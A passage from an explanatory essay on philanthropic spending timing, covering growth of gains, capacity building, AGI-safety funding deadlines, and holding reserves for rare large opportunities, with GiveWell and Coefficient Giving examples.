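Gains can also grow once a fund has spent the money. A family that uses a cash transfer to buy a cow or pay school fees may earn a return on it. If such gains grow by s a year and the fund counts everything up to a fixed date, an early gift has one more year to grow, and the value of waiting falls to

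(1 + r)(1 − h)/((1 + g)(1 + s)).

With s at 2%, the factor in the first example drops from 1.009 to 0.989. But the adjustment is wrong if the gains last for a set number of years after each gift, because a later gift then grows just as much, but the growth starts later.

Spending now can also make later gifts more valuable. Charities need time to hire people and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums well, and Coefficient Giving cites this as its other main reason to donate sooner. GiveWell's experience supports this reasoning. In 2021 it was short of researchers more than good causes, and it held money while it hired. Its research team grew from 38 to 79 in the two years to July 2026, and it now finds far more grants. Waiting helped partly because GiveWell was spending on research in the meantime.

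An uncertain deadline strengthens the case for spending. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled funders who want to raise the chance that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely but don't know when it will arrive. They concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. The simple logarithmic rule gives the same range if the yearly chance of reaching the deadline is between 5% and 35%. The gain over spending only the interest was usually 5% to 15%. A commenter objected that the heaviest spending came after the most likely arrival date. Later that year Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated that a funder who was nearly certain of a medium timeline, and then learned that it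 was short, would gain 40% by changing its schedule. AI has since advanced rapidly, which favours the faster schedules. Funding has grown less predictably, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that as of September 2026 the next large wave depended on two stock-market listings. If AI progress raises the value of those companies, funders will have the most money when the least time remains to use it.

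### Rare, very large opportunities

So far the fund has known roughly what next year's grants will be like. Suppose instead that it must put all its money into one project, and that one project of unpredictable value comes along each year. Let F be the yearly factor, now below 1. The fund's cutoff v is what it expects from waiting:

v = F · E max(X, v).

The cutoff is constant, as it is for a house seller who pays for each offer. The table compares exponential and Pareto project values, both with an average of 1.

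| Loss from waiting a year | Cutoff, exponential | Average wait | Cutoff, Pareto with exponent 2 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 5 years | 1.5 | 9 years |
| 5% | 2.2 | 9 years | 2.2 | 19 years |
| 1% | 3.4 | 29 years | 5.0 | 99 years |

For a Pareto tail with exponent α, the chance that a project clears the best cutoff is (α − 1)(1 − F)/F. With an exponent of 1.1 and a 5% loss (F = 0.95), about one project in 190 clears it. Few trustees would refuse 189 projects in a row, and most would be right to accept one sooner, because the calculation assumes that they know the exponent, which is hard to estimate from a short record.

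A fund that can divide its money has a better option, which is to spend most of it on ordinary grants and hold a reserve. Suppose it can always find grants at 6x, and each year there is a 5% chance of a project at 100x that can absorb $100 million. A dollar in reserve loses 5% by waiting. If the project appears, the dollar does good at 100x, and if not, the fund can spend it at 6x the next year. That makes the dollar worth

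0.95 · (0.05 · 100 + 0.95 · 6) = 10.2x,

so the fund should hold $100 million. It should not hold more, because money that the project can't absorb would only be worth 0.95 · 6, or 5.7x. The reserve should match the size of the rare project, not the average value of the tail.

The case weakens if the fund might miss the project or if others would pay for it.

| Situation | Value of a reserved dollar |
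|---|---|
| The fund always recognises the project, and nobody else would pay | 10.2x |
| The fund recognises it in time only half the time | 7.9x |
| Other funders would pay nine times out of ten | 6.1x |
| Both | 5.9x |

In the last row, the fund should spend the money now at 6x.

GiveWell's largest grant shows that big opportunities can arrive at short notice. In May 2026 it agreed, with co-funding from Coefficient Giving, to spend $276 million on 92 million mosquito nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about two thirds as much as it committed in all of 2025 (GiveWell, 2026). According to *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, the grant seems to rate about 16x, far above the bar, and GiveWell believed that half of the nets would otherwise have gone unfunded. GiveWell did not need to hold the whole sum itself, because a partner with a large endowment could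 act as its reserve. Nets are also an easy case, since GiveWell has years of evidence on them.

Grants for research or policy change are harder to judge. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how its staff and GiveWell's assessed samples of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates were 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but about three times as high for its own, many of which were long shots. With a bar of 6x, Coefficient Giving could therefore rate a grant at 12x and approve it, while GiveWell rated it at 4x and rejected it.

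A very high estimate is also likely to be too high, because estimates stand out partly through error. Suppose true values follow a power law with exponent α, and estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. A project estimated at 20x is then worth about 10x on average if α is 2, and about 15x if α is 1.1. A fund should put more trust in an extraordinary estimate when the tail is fatter (α is lower), because extraordinary projects are then more common.

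Small early grants can help a fund decide whether to make larger ones. In January 2021 GiveWell recommended $1 million for a malnutrition programme run by the Alliance for International Medical Action, and it recommended larger sums later that year. A $28 million grant for mosquito nets in Nigeria grew out of a much smaller one to scope the project.
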